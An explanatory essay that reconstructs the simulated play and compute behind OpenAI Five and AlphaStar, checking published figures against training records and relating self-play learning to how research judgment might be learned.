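# How much simulated play OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and the poker programs needed, and how much feedback research offers

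## The comparison and the units it uses

In self-play, a program generates its own training data by playing a game against current or earlier copies of itself. In the late 2010s, this method helped programs reach expert or superhuman strength at several games that had resisted computers for longer than chess did. OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. AlphaStar, from Google's DeepMind, reached professional level at the strategy game StarCraft II, and several poker programs beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em. Training these programs took more simulated play than any human could match. OpenAI said in its April 2019 announcement that OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years.

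Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to predict which ideas or experiments will turn out well before anyone does the work. Published definitions differ in scope. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI models with human experts, includes picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, which it measures by citations. The essay *You can't skip exploration* describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information. All three involve predicting what will turn out well. Game-playing programs learn a prediction of the same general kind, called a value function, which estimates from the present position how a game will end or how much reward will follow.

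If research judgment is a learned prediction of which work will succeed, much as a value function predicts who will win a game, are there enough graded outcomes to learn it from? A graded outcome is a choice or prediction together with a later verdict on it, such as a game's result, an experiment's score or a paper's reception. A game program gets more of them when its owners run more computers. A laboratory mostly can't get more this way, and one argument holds that research outcomes are too few for anyone to learn research judgment the way OpenAI Five learned Dota. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment", but thought the limitation might be less serious than it sounds, because it had trained a system entirely in simulation to control a robot hand, and the system then worked on a physical robot.

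### How a program learns from its own games

OpenAI Five is a good running example because *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes its training in detail. The program has a policy, which turns what the player has observed so far into a probability for each available action, and a value function. One neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers produces both.

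Training repeats a loop. At every time step of a game, the program feeds its observation into the network, draws an action from the policy's probabilities and passes that action to the game. In 80 per cent of games its opponent was the latest version of itself, and in the rest an older version. The program records its observations, actions and rewards. An optimiser then adjusts the value function so that its predictions are closer to what happened, and adjusts the policy so that actions that went better than predicted become more likely and the others less likely. The updated network then goes back to the machines that play the games.

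"Better than predicted" has an exact meaning. For an action at time step *t* the basic quantity is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where V(sₜ) is the value function's prediction before the action, rₜ the reward during that step, V(sₜ₊₁) the prediction afterwards, and γ a number slightly below one that discounts later rewards. Suppose the only reward is 1 for a win, and γ is close enough to one to ignore. A chess program rates its chances at 0.60, blunders a piece, and now rates them at 0.45. The difference is −0.15, and the policy can learn from the blunder at once.

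Ilya Sutskever, one of the researchers on OpenAI Five, used the same lost chess piece to explain value functions to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Without a value function, he said, a model may take thousands of actions and learn nothing until someone grades its finished solution. In his other example, which is closer to research, a model spends a thousand steps on an approach, concludes that it is unpromising, and can then correct the decision to try it, long before it has a solution to submit. Sutskever also said that anything a value function makes possible is possible without one, only more slowly. On his view, then, a good value function lowers the experience requirement (the amount of play or feedback a method needs to reach a stated level of skill).

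The value function needs feedback to become accurate, and in some games only finished games can supply it. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the Go program AlphaGo during a sabbatical, told Dwarkesh Patel in a later interview that Go has no local reward, so nobody knows whether a move was good until the game ends. In Dota 2, Berner and colleagues also rewarded OpenAI Five for events during the game, such as collecting resources, and report that these extra signals were important for successful training. The machines playing the games sent off their records every 256 time steps, about 34 seconds of play, because a game could take up to two hours and an early design that waited for whole games produced updates that were often useless or harmful.

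The best-known poker programs store their strategies in tables and adjust them using "regret", which measures how much better a different action would have done. Like OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, they repeatedly play, record the results and improve.

### Hidden information and horizon

Hidden information means facts that affect a game but that a player cannot see. Chess has none, because both players see the whole board, so the value of a position depends on the pieces and whose turn it is. A poker player sees her own cards and the shared ones but not her opponent's. In the last betting round of a two-player hand of Texas hold'em, she can see seven of the 52 cards, so her opponent could hold any of 45 × 44 ÷ 2 = 990 pairs. The right bet depends on how likely each pair is, given how the opponent has bet. In Dota 2, a team sees only the area around its own units and buildings, so when five enemy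 heroes drop out of view, they may be retreating or waiting in ambush.

Horizon is the time between a decision and the results used to judge it in training, measured in time steps or game time. A poker hand often ends after a few decisions, and a chess game lasts about 80 moves. An average Dota 2 game lasts 45 minutes, or 81,000 frames at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, so an average game had roughly 20,000 time steps.

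A long game does not by itself mean that the program learns over a long horizon. The discount γ sets how far ahead rewards still count, and Berner and colleagues express that distance as

H = T ÷ (1 − γ)

with T the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. One version of OpenAI Five used γ = 0.9993. The formula gives 190 seconds, near enough to the 180 that they report once one allows for the rounding of γ. At 180 seconds the horizon covers about 1,350 time steps, or 7 per cent of an average game.

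### Five measures of experience

Researchers report the amount of training in at least five ways, including episodes, time steps and years of play. An episode is one complete game or task. A time step is one observation and one decision, so an episode may have a few time steps or tens of thousands. Years of play are the total simulated game time across all parallel games, measured at the speed a human would play. A year has 525,600 minutes, enough for 11,680 games of 45 minutes each.

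The remaining units measure computation. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) arithmetic operations a second for one day, which comes to 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), an analysis of the computation behind well-known AI systems, rounds this to 10²⁰. The poker researchers report their computation in core-hours, and a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour. Converting core-hours to operations requires assuming a peak speed for the core and the fraction of that peak the program achieves. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* assumes 17 per cent for ordinary processors. If a core's peak were 50 billion operations a second, it would then do about 3 × 10¹³ operations in an hour, and a petaflop/s-day would equal about 2.8 million core-hours. Halving either the peak speed or the fraction would double that number of core-hours.

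These measures can give different answers about which of two systems had more practice. In a hypothetical racing game, a program called Sprint plays a short course a thousand times, for ten seconds each time, and a program called Marathon plays a long course once, for 10,000 seconds. Sprint makes one decision per second and uses 60 billion operations of training per decision, while Marathon makes five decisions per second and uses 6 billion operations for each. Both simulators run at normal speed, but the short course needs one processor core and the long course needs four.

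| Measure | Sprint | Marathon | Which had more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000 | 1 | Sprint, by 1,000 to 1 |
| Time steps | 10,000 | 50,000 | Marathon, by 5 to 1 |
| Years of play | 0.00032 | 0.00032 | Equal |
| Operations | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | Sprint, by 2 to 1 |
| Core-hours of simulation | 2.8 | 11.1 | Marathon, by 4 to 1 |

All the rows are correct. If the game gives a reward only at the finish, the episode count in the top row matters most for learning. Sprint has had a thousand final results and Marathon only one. Marathon's 50,000 time steps all belong to the same race, so they provide far fewer than 50,000 separate lessons. If the game also gives rewards at checkpoints, Marathon provides much more feedback. For research, the episode count is a natural starting point because it is closest to the number of final results, but it understates the feedback when a project gives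 useful signals before it ends.

The same problem has come up in measuring research judgment, where the apparent pace of progress depends heavily on the measure used. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the leading models' efficiency, meaning how little computing time their experiments need to match an expert's score, has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. The same models' final scores, which leave out computing time, doubled every 14.6 months.

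### How to make an estimate

The amount of play that programs needed should be compared at a fixed skill level, because a program that beats amateurs has usually had far less training than one that beats champions. Jaffe and Sherburn have a good method for this. Since two runs seldom end at the same score, they take the weaker run's final score and measure how much computing time the stronger run had used when it first reached that score. If the expert needed all 40 hours of the budget to reach a score that the model passed after 20, the model was twice as efficient.

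The comparison also needs a fixed unit. In Dota 2 self-play, two teams of five heroes learn from each second of game time, with each hero controlled by its own copy of the network. Counting hero-seconds therefore gives ten times as much experience as counting game-seconds for the same training. The choice of unit matters even more for research. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, a benchmark of AI safety research proposals, has 92 comparisons, each based on the preferences of experienced researchers. Tong and colleagues have 720,341 pairs of papers, judged by citation counts. Both are graded outcomes under the definition above, but they don't measure the same thing. *TIGER* (2026), a study of how to fit generated ideas to one researcher's taste, points to the underlying difficulty that mathematics and code can be checked for correctness, but no single criterion of that kind captures what a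 researcher prefers in an idea.

The operation counts that Berner and colleagues published for OpenAI Five cover only the optimisers, the machines that adjust the network, which made up roughly 30 per cent of the cost. Choosing actions during play took about another 30 per cent, running the game about 30 per cent, and overheads the rest.

After that, rebuild the figure from training throughput, that is, from how fast the system worked and for how long. OpenAI did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network that trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. Two processors × 0.00158 petaflop/s each × 5.5 days × an assumed 33 per cent utilisation gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting the arithmetic directly (1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs × 2 operations per pair × 3 for the forward and backward passes) gives 0.0054. OpenAI rounds along the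 way, and a reader who repeats the sums will get 0.0057 and 0.0056. For a game-playing program the rebuilt quantity is often play, and the formula is

play generated = rate at which the optimisers consume data × training time ÷ sample reuse

Sample reuse is the average number of times each recorded piece of play goes into an update. Berner and colleagues kept it near one because small early experiments showed that using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. The amount of play is the amount of data used in updates divided by the sample reuse, so leaving out the division for a system with a reuse of eight overstates the play eightfold.

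If the rebuilt figure differs much from the published one, the gap needs an explanation before either is used. OpenAI aimed only to be accurate within a factor of two or three, so a mismatch of 20 per cent needs no explanation. Larger gaps usually have a mundane cause. For example, OpenAI Five's run lasted ten months, but restarts and reversions cut the actual training to 180 days, so multiplying a daily rate by the full ten months would overstate the total by nearly two thirds.

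The comparison comes only after these steps, and its result describes a method at a given date. Jang told Dwarkesh Patel that KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020, cut the computation needed to train a very strong player from scratch about 40-fold. The rules of Go had not changed, so the saving came from the method. He was also unsure whether KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught program, so the 40-fold figure may not compare players of equal skill. *You can't skip exploration* divides "sample efficiency" into drawing more general lessons from each observation and choosing more informative observations. A researcher can do both, but a raw count of outcomes doesn't measure either.

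## Counting OpenAI Five's games, years of play and compute

In June 2018, when OpenAI Five had only begun to beat amateur teams, OpenAI (2018) reported that the program played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. The total was about 10,000 years by The International, the August 2018 tournament where the program lost both its matches to professional teams. In April 2019, after the match with the world champions, OpenAI put the total at about 45,000 years.

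The figure of 180 years a day describes the system on 6 June 2018. The training run that led to the championship match started on 30 June, so the 45,000 years do not include that earlier play. Some accounts from that month give 900 years a day instead. NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision* explains that this is the same play with each of the five heroes counted separately, and The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) gives both numbers in one sentence. Counted by hero, the final total would be 225,000 years. Either count is valid, but mixing them makes the rate appear to fall from 900 years a day in 2018 to an average of 250 in 2019, when on the same basis it rose from 180 to 250.

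The average of 250 years a day covers only the 180 days of training, which gives 250 × 180 = 45,000 years. Counting all 287 days from 30 June to the match on 13 April would give nearly 72,000. Much of the time without training seems to fall late in the run. Berner and colleagues number the successive versions of the network, and the count rose by about 82,000 in the first seven weeks but by fewer than 9,000 between 23 January and 5 April 2019.

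### From years to games and decisions

At 45 minutes a game, 45,000 years is about 530 million games. The least certain figure is the 45 minutes, which is the usual length of a Dota 2 game and not a measurement of self-play. Berner and colleagues list 24 matches between OpenAI Five and strong human teams, which lasted 31 minutes on average, partly because nine ended in surrender. If self-play games were that short, the total would be about 760 million games, and at 25 minutes about 950 million. Two equally strong copies may well take longer to finish a game than a strong program playing a weaker team, so the true number could be anywhere between half a billion and a billion.

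OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times per second of game time, so 45,000 years contains about 1.1 × 10¹³ time steps, however long each game lasted. At each step the network chose an action for each of the team's five heroes, which makes about 5 × 10¹³ choices. Someone who played eight hours a day for twenty years would spend 6.7 years in the game, so OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 6,700 such careers.

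### Rebuilding the total from the training records

Berner and colleagues published enough detail for a reader to check the 45,000 years without relying on OpenAI's own sum. They count training in iterations. In each iteration the optimisers adjust the network 32 times, each time using one batch of recorded play, and then publish a new version. The total is therefore

years of play = iterations × 32 × time steps per batch × 0.1333 seconds ÷ 31,536,000 seconds in a year ÷ sample reuse

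By 5 April 2019, eight days before the championship match, the run had reached iteration 220,076. The batch size varied with the number of machines available, from 983,040 to 3,145,728 time steps. Assuming each sample was used once, the run's total is 29,000 years of play if every batch was the smallest size and 94,000 if every batch was the largest. Sample reuse actually varied between 0.8 and 2.7, which could widen the range to between 11,000 and 117,000 years.

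That range is too wide to confirm the published total, but splitting the run at The International narrows it and supports the total. The tournament matches took place on 22 and 23 August 2018, when the run was at roughly iteration 88,000. With the smallest batch, 88,000 iterations come to 11,700 years, compared with OpenAI's figure of about 10,000. A sample reuse of 1.2 would explain the difference, and so might rounding. The other 132,000 iterations must then account for the remaining 35,000 years, which requires an average batch of about two million time steps. Berner and colleagues give that size as typical, with one batch every two seconds. (They write "frames", but they use that word for time steps elsewhere when they report batch sizes.)

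### Rerun and the play needed for the same skill

OpenAI Five played the 45,000 years of games while OpenAI was still designing the system. During the ten months, the team enlarged the network from about 44 million to 157 million adjustable numbers, gave it new observations and actions, and adapted it to three updates to Dota 2. After each change, the team used techniques it called "surgery" to transfer the trained network to the new set-up, so that training could continue without starting again. Some of the experiments along the way were not worth the resources they used. In the last days before The International, the team kept changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) by hand, hoping for a late improvement. It later called this kind of frantic searching "designing skyscrapers".

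Once the design had settled, OpenAI trained a second program from scratch with the final network and the final version of the game, in a run it called Rerun. The paper's main text gives the end date as 12 June 2019, but an appendix gives it as 12 July. July must be right, since the run began on 18 May and, according to the paper, took two months.

Rerun is much easier to count, because its batch size stayed at 983,040 time steps and its sample reuse stayed between 1.0 and 1.1. It ran for about 56,000 iterations:

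56,000 × 32 × 983,040 × 0.1333 ÷ 31,536,000 ≈ 7,400 years

Correcting for sample reuse lowers the estimate for Rerun to between 6,800 and 7,400 years of play. Rerun therefore played about a sixth as much as OpenAI Five, and it used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute compared with OpenAI Five's 770. After training, it won over 98 per cent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

The paper also gives Rerun's skill at several points, which allows the comparison at a fixed level that the previous section recommended. OpenAI measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating it calculated from games against a pool of 83 reference programs. A program that acts at random rates 0, and a program rated about 8.3 points above another wins 80 per cent of their games. A simple hand-written program that beats beginners but not amateurs rates about 105. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions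 rates 254.

| Rerun's iterations | Days of training | Years of play, before correcting for reuse | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 13 | 2,000 | 210 |
| 23,000 | 20 | 3,100 | 232 |
| 43,000 | 33 | 5,700 | 245 |
| 54,000 | 42 | 7,200 | 258 |

Rerun overtook the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions after somewhere between 5,700 and 7,200 years of simulated play. The ratings don't quite fit Rerun's 98 per cent win rate against that version. A four-point lead would mean winning about two games in three, and a 98 per cent win rate would take a lead of about 20 points. Either Rerun improved sharply in its last 2,000 iterations, just after OpenAI began to cut the learning rate, or the ratings understate how much better it was.

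The version that lost at The International had already played for about 10,000 years, longer than Rerun ever did. Its network was less than a third the size of Rerun's, it used an earlier set of observations and actions, and its settings had changed differently over training. OpenAI attributed its later success to eight times more training compute, which fairly describes what changed between August and April. Rerun's results suggest that much of that compute went into finding a design that could have reached the same level with far less play.

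Rerun's 7,400 years of play arguably understate the training needed to learn Dota 2. Berner and colleagues point out that nobody could have trained Rerun first, because its design drew on lessons from the longer run, so the total could reasonably include the play used to work out how to train the system. The 7,400 years are still the better estimate of how much play this method needs to reach champion level. An estimate for the whole project should start from 45,000 years and add Rerun, the June 2018 system and all the smaller experiments.

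OpenAI also helped Rerun by removing one item from the game, a powerful sword that drops when its owner dies and that the enemy can pick up. In an early attempt with every item available, the program got worse when its heroes began to use the sword. OpenAI repeated the experiment without it, and the program kept improving.

### Whether OpenAI counted each game once or twice

If OpenAI trained on both teams' records, each hour of a game would give two hours of recorded play, so the totals reconstructed above would be nearly twice the game time that the simulators ran.

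In the appendix on self-play, Berner and colleagues explain how they chose opponents but don't mention whose records went to the optimisers. A 2018 Quartz report described the bots as learning from the successes and failures of each side, which suggests that both teams' records were used, but a journalist's paraphrase is weak evidence for this kind of detail.

If OpenAI used both teams' records in the 80 per cent of games where the newest version played itself, and only the newest version's records in the rest, each game would yield on average 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 times its own length in recorded play. The published 45,000 years agrees with the amount of data the optimisers consumed, so it would already count most games twice. The actual game time would be 45,000 ÷ 1.8 = 25,000 years, or about 290 million games of 45 minutes. For Rerun, it would be about 4,100 years.

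The number of processors provides a rough check on whether games were counted once or twice. Rerun played 7,400 years in about 44 days, or 170 years a day. If each game was counted once, OpenAI would have needed about 62,000 games running at once at normal speed, or 124,000 at the half speed it actually used. Rerun had 51,200 processors for running the game, so each would have run about 2.4 games. With the double count, each would have run about 1.3. Both are plausible, and Berner and colleagues don't report how many games each processor ran, so the totals remain uncertain by a factor of 1.8. That uncertainty is smaller than the difference between OpenAI Five and Rerun, and it affects both in the same way.

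### What the 770 petaflop/s-days cover

Berner and colleagues estimate that OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days when it met the world champions, and 820 ± 50 when OpenAI switched it off nine days later. OpenAI rounded this to 800 in its announcement. The researchers divided the run into segments between major changes. For each segment, they multiplied the number of adjustments by the number of graphics processors and by the operations each processor did per adjustment, as measured by their software. They put the error at 5 to 10 per cent.

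The direct count that OpenAI used for AlexNet gives a rough check on Rerun's compute. With 158.5 million adjustable numbers, two operations for each, a factor of three for the forward and backward passes, and five heroes, a time step requires 158.5 million × 2 × 3 × 5 = 4.8 billion operations. Rerun's 1.76 × 10¹² time steps would then take 97 petaflop/s-days, against the published 150. The estimate is expected to be low because the network applies some of its numbers many times per step, once for each of up to 189 units on the map. Leaving out the factor of five would give only 19 petaflop/s-days, so the check confirms that each time step in the batch covers a whole team.

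OpenAI's announcement implies that the first 10,000 years of play used about 100 petaflop/s-days of compute and the next 35,000 used about 700. That is 0.01 petaflop/s-days per year of play before The International and 0.02 after it. Rerun, which had the larger network from the start, also used 0.02 per year, which is a good reason to think that the published years and the rebuilt years measure the same thing.

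All of these figures cover only the optimisers. Dividing 770 by their 30 per cent share of the cost gives about 2,600, but this doesn't measure total compute, because much of the other machines' work didn't consist of the same kind of arithmetic. The operations used to choose actions are easier to estimate, because each choice takes only a forward pass, about a third of the arithmetic of learning from the same time step. With a sample reuse of one, that adds about 260 petaflop/s-days if both teams' records went into training, or about 510 if only one team's did, because the other team still had to play. The neural network's total arithmetic was therefore roughly 1,000 to 1,300 petaflop/s-days.

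The compute used to run the game itself is better measured in core-hours. OpenAI Five ran the game on between 80,000 and 172,800 processors over 180 days. If each processor is a single core, as in OpenAI's description of the June 2018 system, the simulation took between 350 and 750 million core-hours. Rerun took about 54 million. Dota 2 is slow to simulate. OpenAI noted in 2018 that the game's logic takes milliseconds to execute for each frame, while a chess or Go engine needs nanoseconds.

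The compute figure also leaves out failed experiments and any training before the last restart from scratch. Berner and colleagues therefore advise taking OpenAI Five's number "with a large grain of salt", but say the warning doesn't apply to Rerun.

### How much of the play the training method wasted

Less play than even Rerun's 7,400 years would have been enough. Berner and colleagues ran a series of smaller experiments, at about an eighth of Rerun's scale and for about a week each, which show how some training settings affected the amount of play needed. They compared runs by "speedup", the number of network versions a standard run needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating divided by the number the altered run needed. The results come from early training, at ratings of 175 and below, and most altered settings had only one run. Four identical standard runs differed from one another by about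 two rating points.

The first of these experiments varied the batch size from 61,000 to 1,966,000 time steps. Larger batches make each adjustment more reliable, so the program needs fewer of them. The team had hoped that doubling the batch size would halve the number of adjustments, but the reduction was much smaller. With batches of the size used for Rerun, eight times the standard 123,000 time steps, the program reached a rating of 175 only about 2.5 times as fast.

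OpenAI therefore used more play to train faster. To reach the same early rating, the large batch used 8 ÷ 2.5 = 3.2 times as much play as the small one. Berner and colleagues estimate that Rerun's result might have taken five months with the small batch instead of two. If the same ratio held up to Rerun's final level, the small-batch run would have needed only about 2,300 years of play. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since the researchers suspect that large batches become more useful as the program improves. They also didn't tune the learning rate separately for each batch size, which could shift the ratio either way.

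The team next tested the effect of staleness, the number of versions by which the network has moved on between playing a piece of the game and learning from it. To create delay, the team made the game machines hold their records in queues of up to 32 entries before sending them. An extra delay of about eight versions, only a few minutes in a run lasting months, slowed learning considerably. The team had expected slightly old data to be nearly as good as fresh data, given large batches and small adjustments. In the final system it aimed for a delay of no more than one version.

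Keeping the data perfectly fresh would have required the optimisers to wait for the game machines. In a separate test, a system without that wait reached a rating of 150 nearly three times as fast as one with it, in about the same number of iterations. Letting the machines run independently therefore saved time and, as long as the delay stayed short, required little extra play.

The last experiment, on sample reuse, matters most for the comparison with research, because the obvious remedy for scarce play is to learn from each piece of it more than once. The team cut the number of game machines to a half, a quarter and an eighth but left the optimisers unchanged, so the optimisers had to reuse the same records. Using each record two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and heavier reuse did more damage. With an eighth of the game machines, each record went into about six adjustments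 on average, and the program seemed to get stuck at a rating below 75, so the hand-written program, rated 105, would have beaten it easily.

The halved speed cancels most of the benefit. A program that uses each record twice needs half as much new play per adjustment, but if it then needs twice as many adjustments, it uses the same amount of play and does twice the computation. Fewer game machines also meant fewer games in progress at once, so the data was less varied as well as more heavily used, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

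Doubling the number of game machines gave a small improvement, even though half of what they produced then went unused. The extra machines helped because the optimisers picked records at random, and a larger supply reduced repeats. With an average reuse of one, and if each pick were independent, about 37 per cent of the records would never be used and 26 per cent would be used at least twice. Berner and colleagues concluded that the results show how inefficiently their algorithms use data, since the algorithms couldn't learn usefully from the same experience for more than a couple of adjustments.

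A person can return to a remembered loss years later and learn something new from it. OpenAI Five's training method got little from a record of play after the first use and did worse when the record was a few minutes old. The thousands of years of play therefore reflect this method's need for data at least as much as the difficulty of Dota 2, and they don't directly estimate how many outcomes other learners would need.

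### What level of skill the play bought

OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. The first game lasted 38 minutes and the second 21. From 18 to 21 April 2019 OpenAI let the public play against it, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. Twenty-nine teams beat it, 42 times in all. The win rate is slightly inflated, because 3,140 of the 7,215 wins were games that the human players abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Most of those players were presumably losing or expected to lose. Without the abandoned games, the win rate is still 99.0 per cent.

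OpenAI Five mastered a reduced version of Dota 2. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five could play with or against only 17 of them. OpenAI also removed the items that let one player control several units at a time. Hand-written rules determined which items and abilities the heroes acquired, which items they kept ready for use, and how the team's courier moved. Berner and colleagues think the program would have become stronger still with control over these decisions, but learning them would have taken extra work and might have made training unstable. The rules, and the rewards the team devised for events during the game, gave the system some human knowledge of Dota 2, so it needed fewer years of play than a program that had to learn everything for itself would have needed.

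How much more play the full game would take is uncertain. With 17 heroes there are 4.9 million possible pairs of opposing teams. Rerun's 7,400 years make about 87 million games of 45 minutes, or roughly 18 games for each pair. With 117 heroes the number of pairs is about 2 × 10¹⁶, and a program could meet only a tiny fraction of them. It would have to carry over what it learned from one line-up to another. The small experiments suggest that it could: training with 80 heroes was only about 20 per cent slower than with 17, and Berner and colleagues guess that a run on Rerun's scale would need about 20 per cent more time. OpenAI's attempt on the main system was less encouraging. After several weeks with up to 25 heroes, the program played the new ones at about the level of the 95th percentile of players, and it was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the championship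 match. OpenAI never found out why. The 20 per cent comes from early training, where the opponents are weak, and I would not be surprised if

 the penalty grew with the strength of the opposition.

The program discovered some things that human players already knew and could pass on. By June 2018 it had learned on its own to give up the safer part of its territory in exchange for the enemy's, a tactic that professionals had adopted only in the previous few years. The commentator Blitz, a former professional, told OpenAI that he had learned it after eight years of play, when a professional team explained it to him.

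## Counting AlphaStar's games, years of play and compute

Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar learned from recordings of human games before it started to play. Its game, StarCraft II, is usually a contest between two players. Each player picks one of three "races" (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and strategies, then gathers resources and builds a base and an army. Players see enemy units only where their own units can see them, and a player loses once all their buildings are gone.

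DeepMind presented two versions of AlphaStar in 2019, and writers often mix up their training figures. *AlphaStar* (DeepMind, 2019), a post from January, describes the first, which had beaten each of the professional players TLO and MaNa 5–0. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the second, which played ranked games online against the public.

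| | January version | Version in *Nature* |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss only | All three |
| View | Whole map at once | Through a movable camera |
| Training by self-play | 14 days | 44 days |
| Processors (TPUs) per agent | 16 | 32 |
| Agents in training together | Not given | 12 |
| Published play per agent | Up to 200 years | Not given |

PC Gamer's *How a team of AI researchers took on all comers at StarCraft* combines the second version's 44 days of training with the first version's 200 years of play. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) presents the January figures as the training needed for the program that later ranked above 99.8 per cent of players.

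DeepMind gave 200 years as the most that any agent had played, which is about 10.5 million games at ten minutes each. The figure may leave out some earlier training. Another DeepMind post titled *AlphaStar*, from October 2019, lists as an improvement that the second version started only from agents trained on human games, and no longer from agents left over from past experiments.

### Rebuilding the play of the second version

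The paper in *Nature* gives no years of play, but its methods section has the numbers needed to work them out. Each agent's learner, the counterpart of OpenAI Five's optimisers, processed about 50,000 time steps a second and used each recorded step twice. Over 44 days that comes to

50,000 × 44 × 86,400 ÷ 2 ≈ 95 billion distinct time steps

With every action, AlphaStar also chose how long to wait before it next looked at the game. The wait averaged 0.37 seconds, so the agent played for

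95 billion × 0.37 ÷ 31,536,000 ≈ 1,100 years

or about 59 million games of ten minutes. Twelve agents trained side by side, which makes about 13,400 years and 700 million games for all of them.

The 50,000 steps a second might be a peak rate, but other figures in the paper suggest that the average was close to it. Each agent meant for matches against people saved a copy of itself every two billion steps. The fortieth copy appeared on day 20, which implies about 46,000 steps a second. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a smaller project of the same kind at the Chinese company Tencent, also gives 46,000, calculated from the total of almost 900 saved copies in 44 days. At that rate the agent played for about 1,030 years.

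The number of matches in progress gives another check on the estimate of 1,100 years. Each agent had 16,000 matches running at once, which at normal speed would have produced about 1,900 years of play in 44 days. To produce 1,100 years, they would have had to run at 58 per cent of normal speed, which is believable because each processor core handled nearly four matches. This doesn't rule out a higher total. If the 50,000 steps a second counted each record only once, the agent played for 2,200 years and the matches ran slightly faster than normal.

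### Vinyals's estimate of 200 years

Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, estimated that the second version had played for roughly 200 human years, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*. That is less than a fifth of the rebuilt figure for one agent, and an even smaller share of the total for all twelve.

The difference between peak and average throughput accounts for only 8 per cent, but the assumed length of a step could account for much more. Spreading 200 years over 95 billion steps gives 0.066 seconds a step, whereas a game frame lasts 0.045 seconds. Treating each step as a single frame would give 136 years, or 271 without accounting for the learner's using each step twice. The mistake would be easy to make, because the paper uses "time-steps" for frames in one place and "agent steps" for AlphaStar's decisions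 in another. A ten-minute game has about 13,000 frames but only about 1,600 decisions.

Vinyals may also have been repeating the January figure, or the reporter may have attached it to the wrong version. The second version trained for about three times as long on twice as many processors per agent. Scaling the January figure to match gives 200 × (44 ÷ 14) × 2 ≈ 1,260 years, fairly close to the rebuilt total. The comparison is rough because the network and the interface had changed and the 200 years was a maximum.

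No published source settles the question. The rebuilt figure is better because a reader can check every input, but it is only precise enough to state as "about a thousand years."

### Compute and cost

The processor time is less uncertain. Twelve agents each used 32 TPUs, Google's processors for neural networks, for 44 days, or about 16,900 TPU-days in total. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) prices this at $3,244,032, using Google's list price of $8 an hour for an eight-core TPU. The estimate excludes tuning, evaluation and the ordinary processors that ran the game. Silver had told Rock Paper Shotgun that he didn't think the cost would come to "a shocking number". He also said that an academic institution could probably match the results if it used its resources effectively.

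Converting TPU-days to operations takes two assumptions. If each TPU had a peak of 420 trillion operations a second and achieved 33 per cent of it, the utilisation OpenAI assumed for AlexNet, the total was about 2,300 petaflop/s-days. Half of the TPUs did the learning and half chose actions, so the learning took about 1,200 petaflop/s-days, the figure comparable to OpenAI Five's published 770. The true utilisation could easily have been half as high, which would halve both AlphaStar estimates.

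Running the game took 50,400 processor cores for 44 days, or 53 million core-hours. OpenAI's Rerun used about 54 million.

### Why a league of opponents multiplies the play

StarCraft has strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that plays only against its latest version may learn to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, and by then have forgotten how to beat rock. It can repeat this cycle indefinitely without becoming harder to beat.

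DeepMind's remedy was the league, a growing collection of opponents that includes frozen copies from earlier in training. Three of the twelve agents, one for each race, were "main agents", the ones that would play people. A main agent spent 35 per cent of its games on self-play against the newest main agents and 50 per cent against past players of every kind. The remaining 15 per cent went to opponents it had forgotten how to beat and to strong exploiters, which are described below. When choosing among past players, the program picked each with a probability proportional to

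(1 − x)ᵖ

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p sets how strongly the choice favours hard ones. If p is 1, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up five times as often as one it beats nine times in ten. An opponent that it always beats never comes up, which avoids wasting games.

The other nine agents were exploiters that looked for weaknesses. Three main exploiters played only against the main agents, and six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. An exploiter that found a weakness left a frozen copy in the league, so the main agents had to learn to counter it. Vinyals and colleagues counted around three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter but only about 200 among main agents alone, which suggests that the main agents mostly improved without cycling through the same strategies.

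DeepMind tested parts of this arrangement in smaller experiments, with one map, one race and 10 billion steps, or about 60 years of play. It measured strength with Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means winning roughly 73 to 84 per cent of games, depending on which of the paper's two approximately equal formulas is used. Plain self-play reached 1,519 points, almost as many as the 1,540 of self-play mixed with games against past players. But plain self-play forgot much more. Its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the mixture. Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

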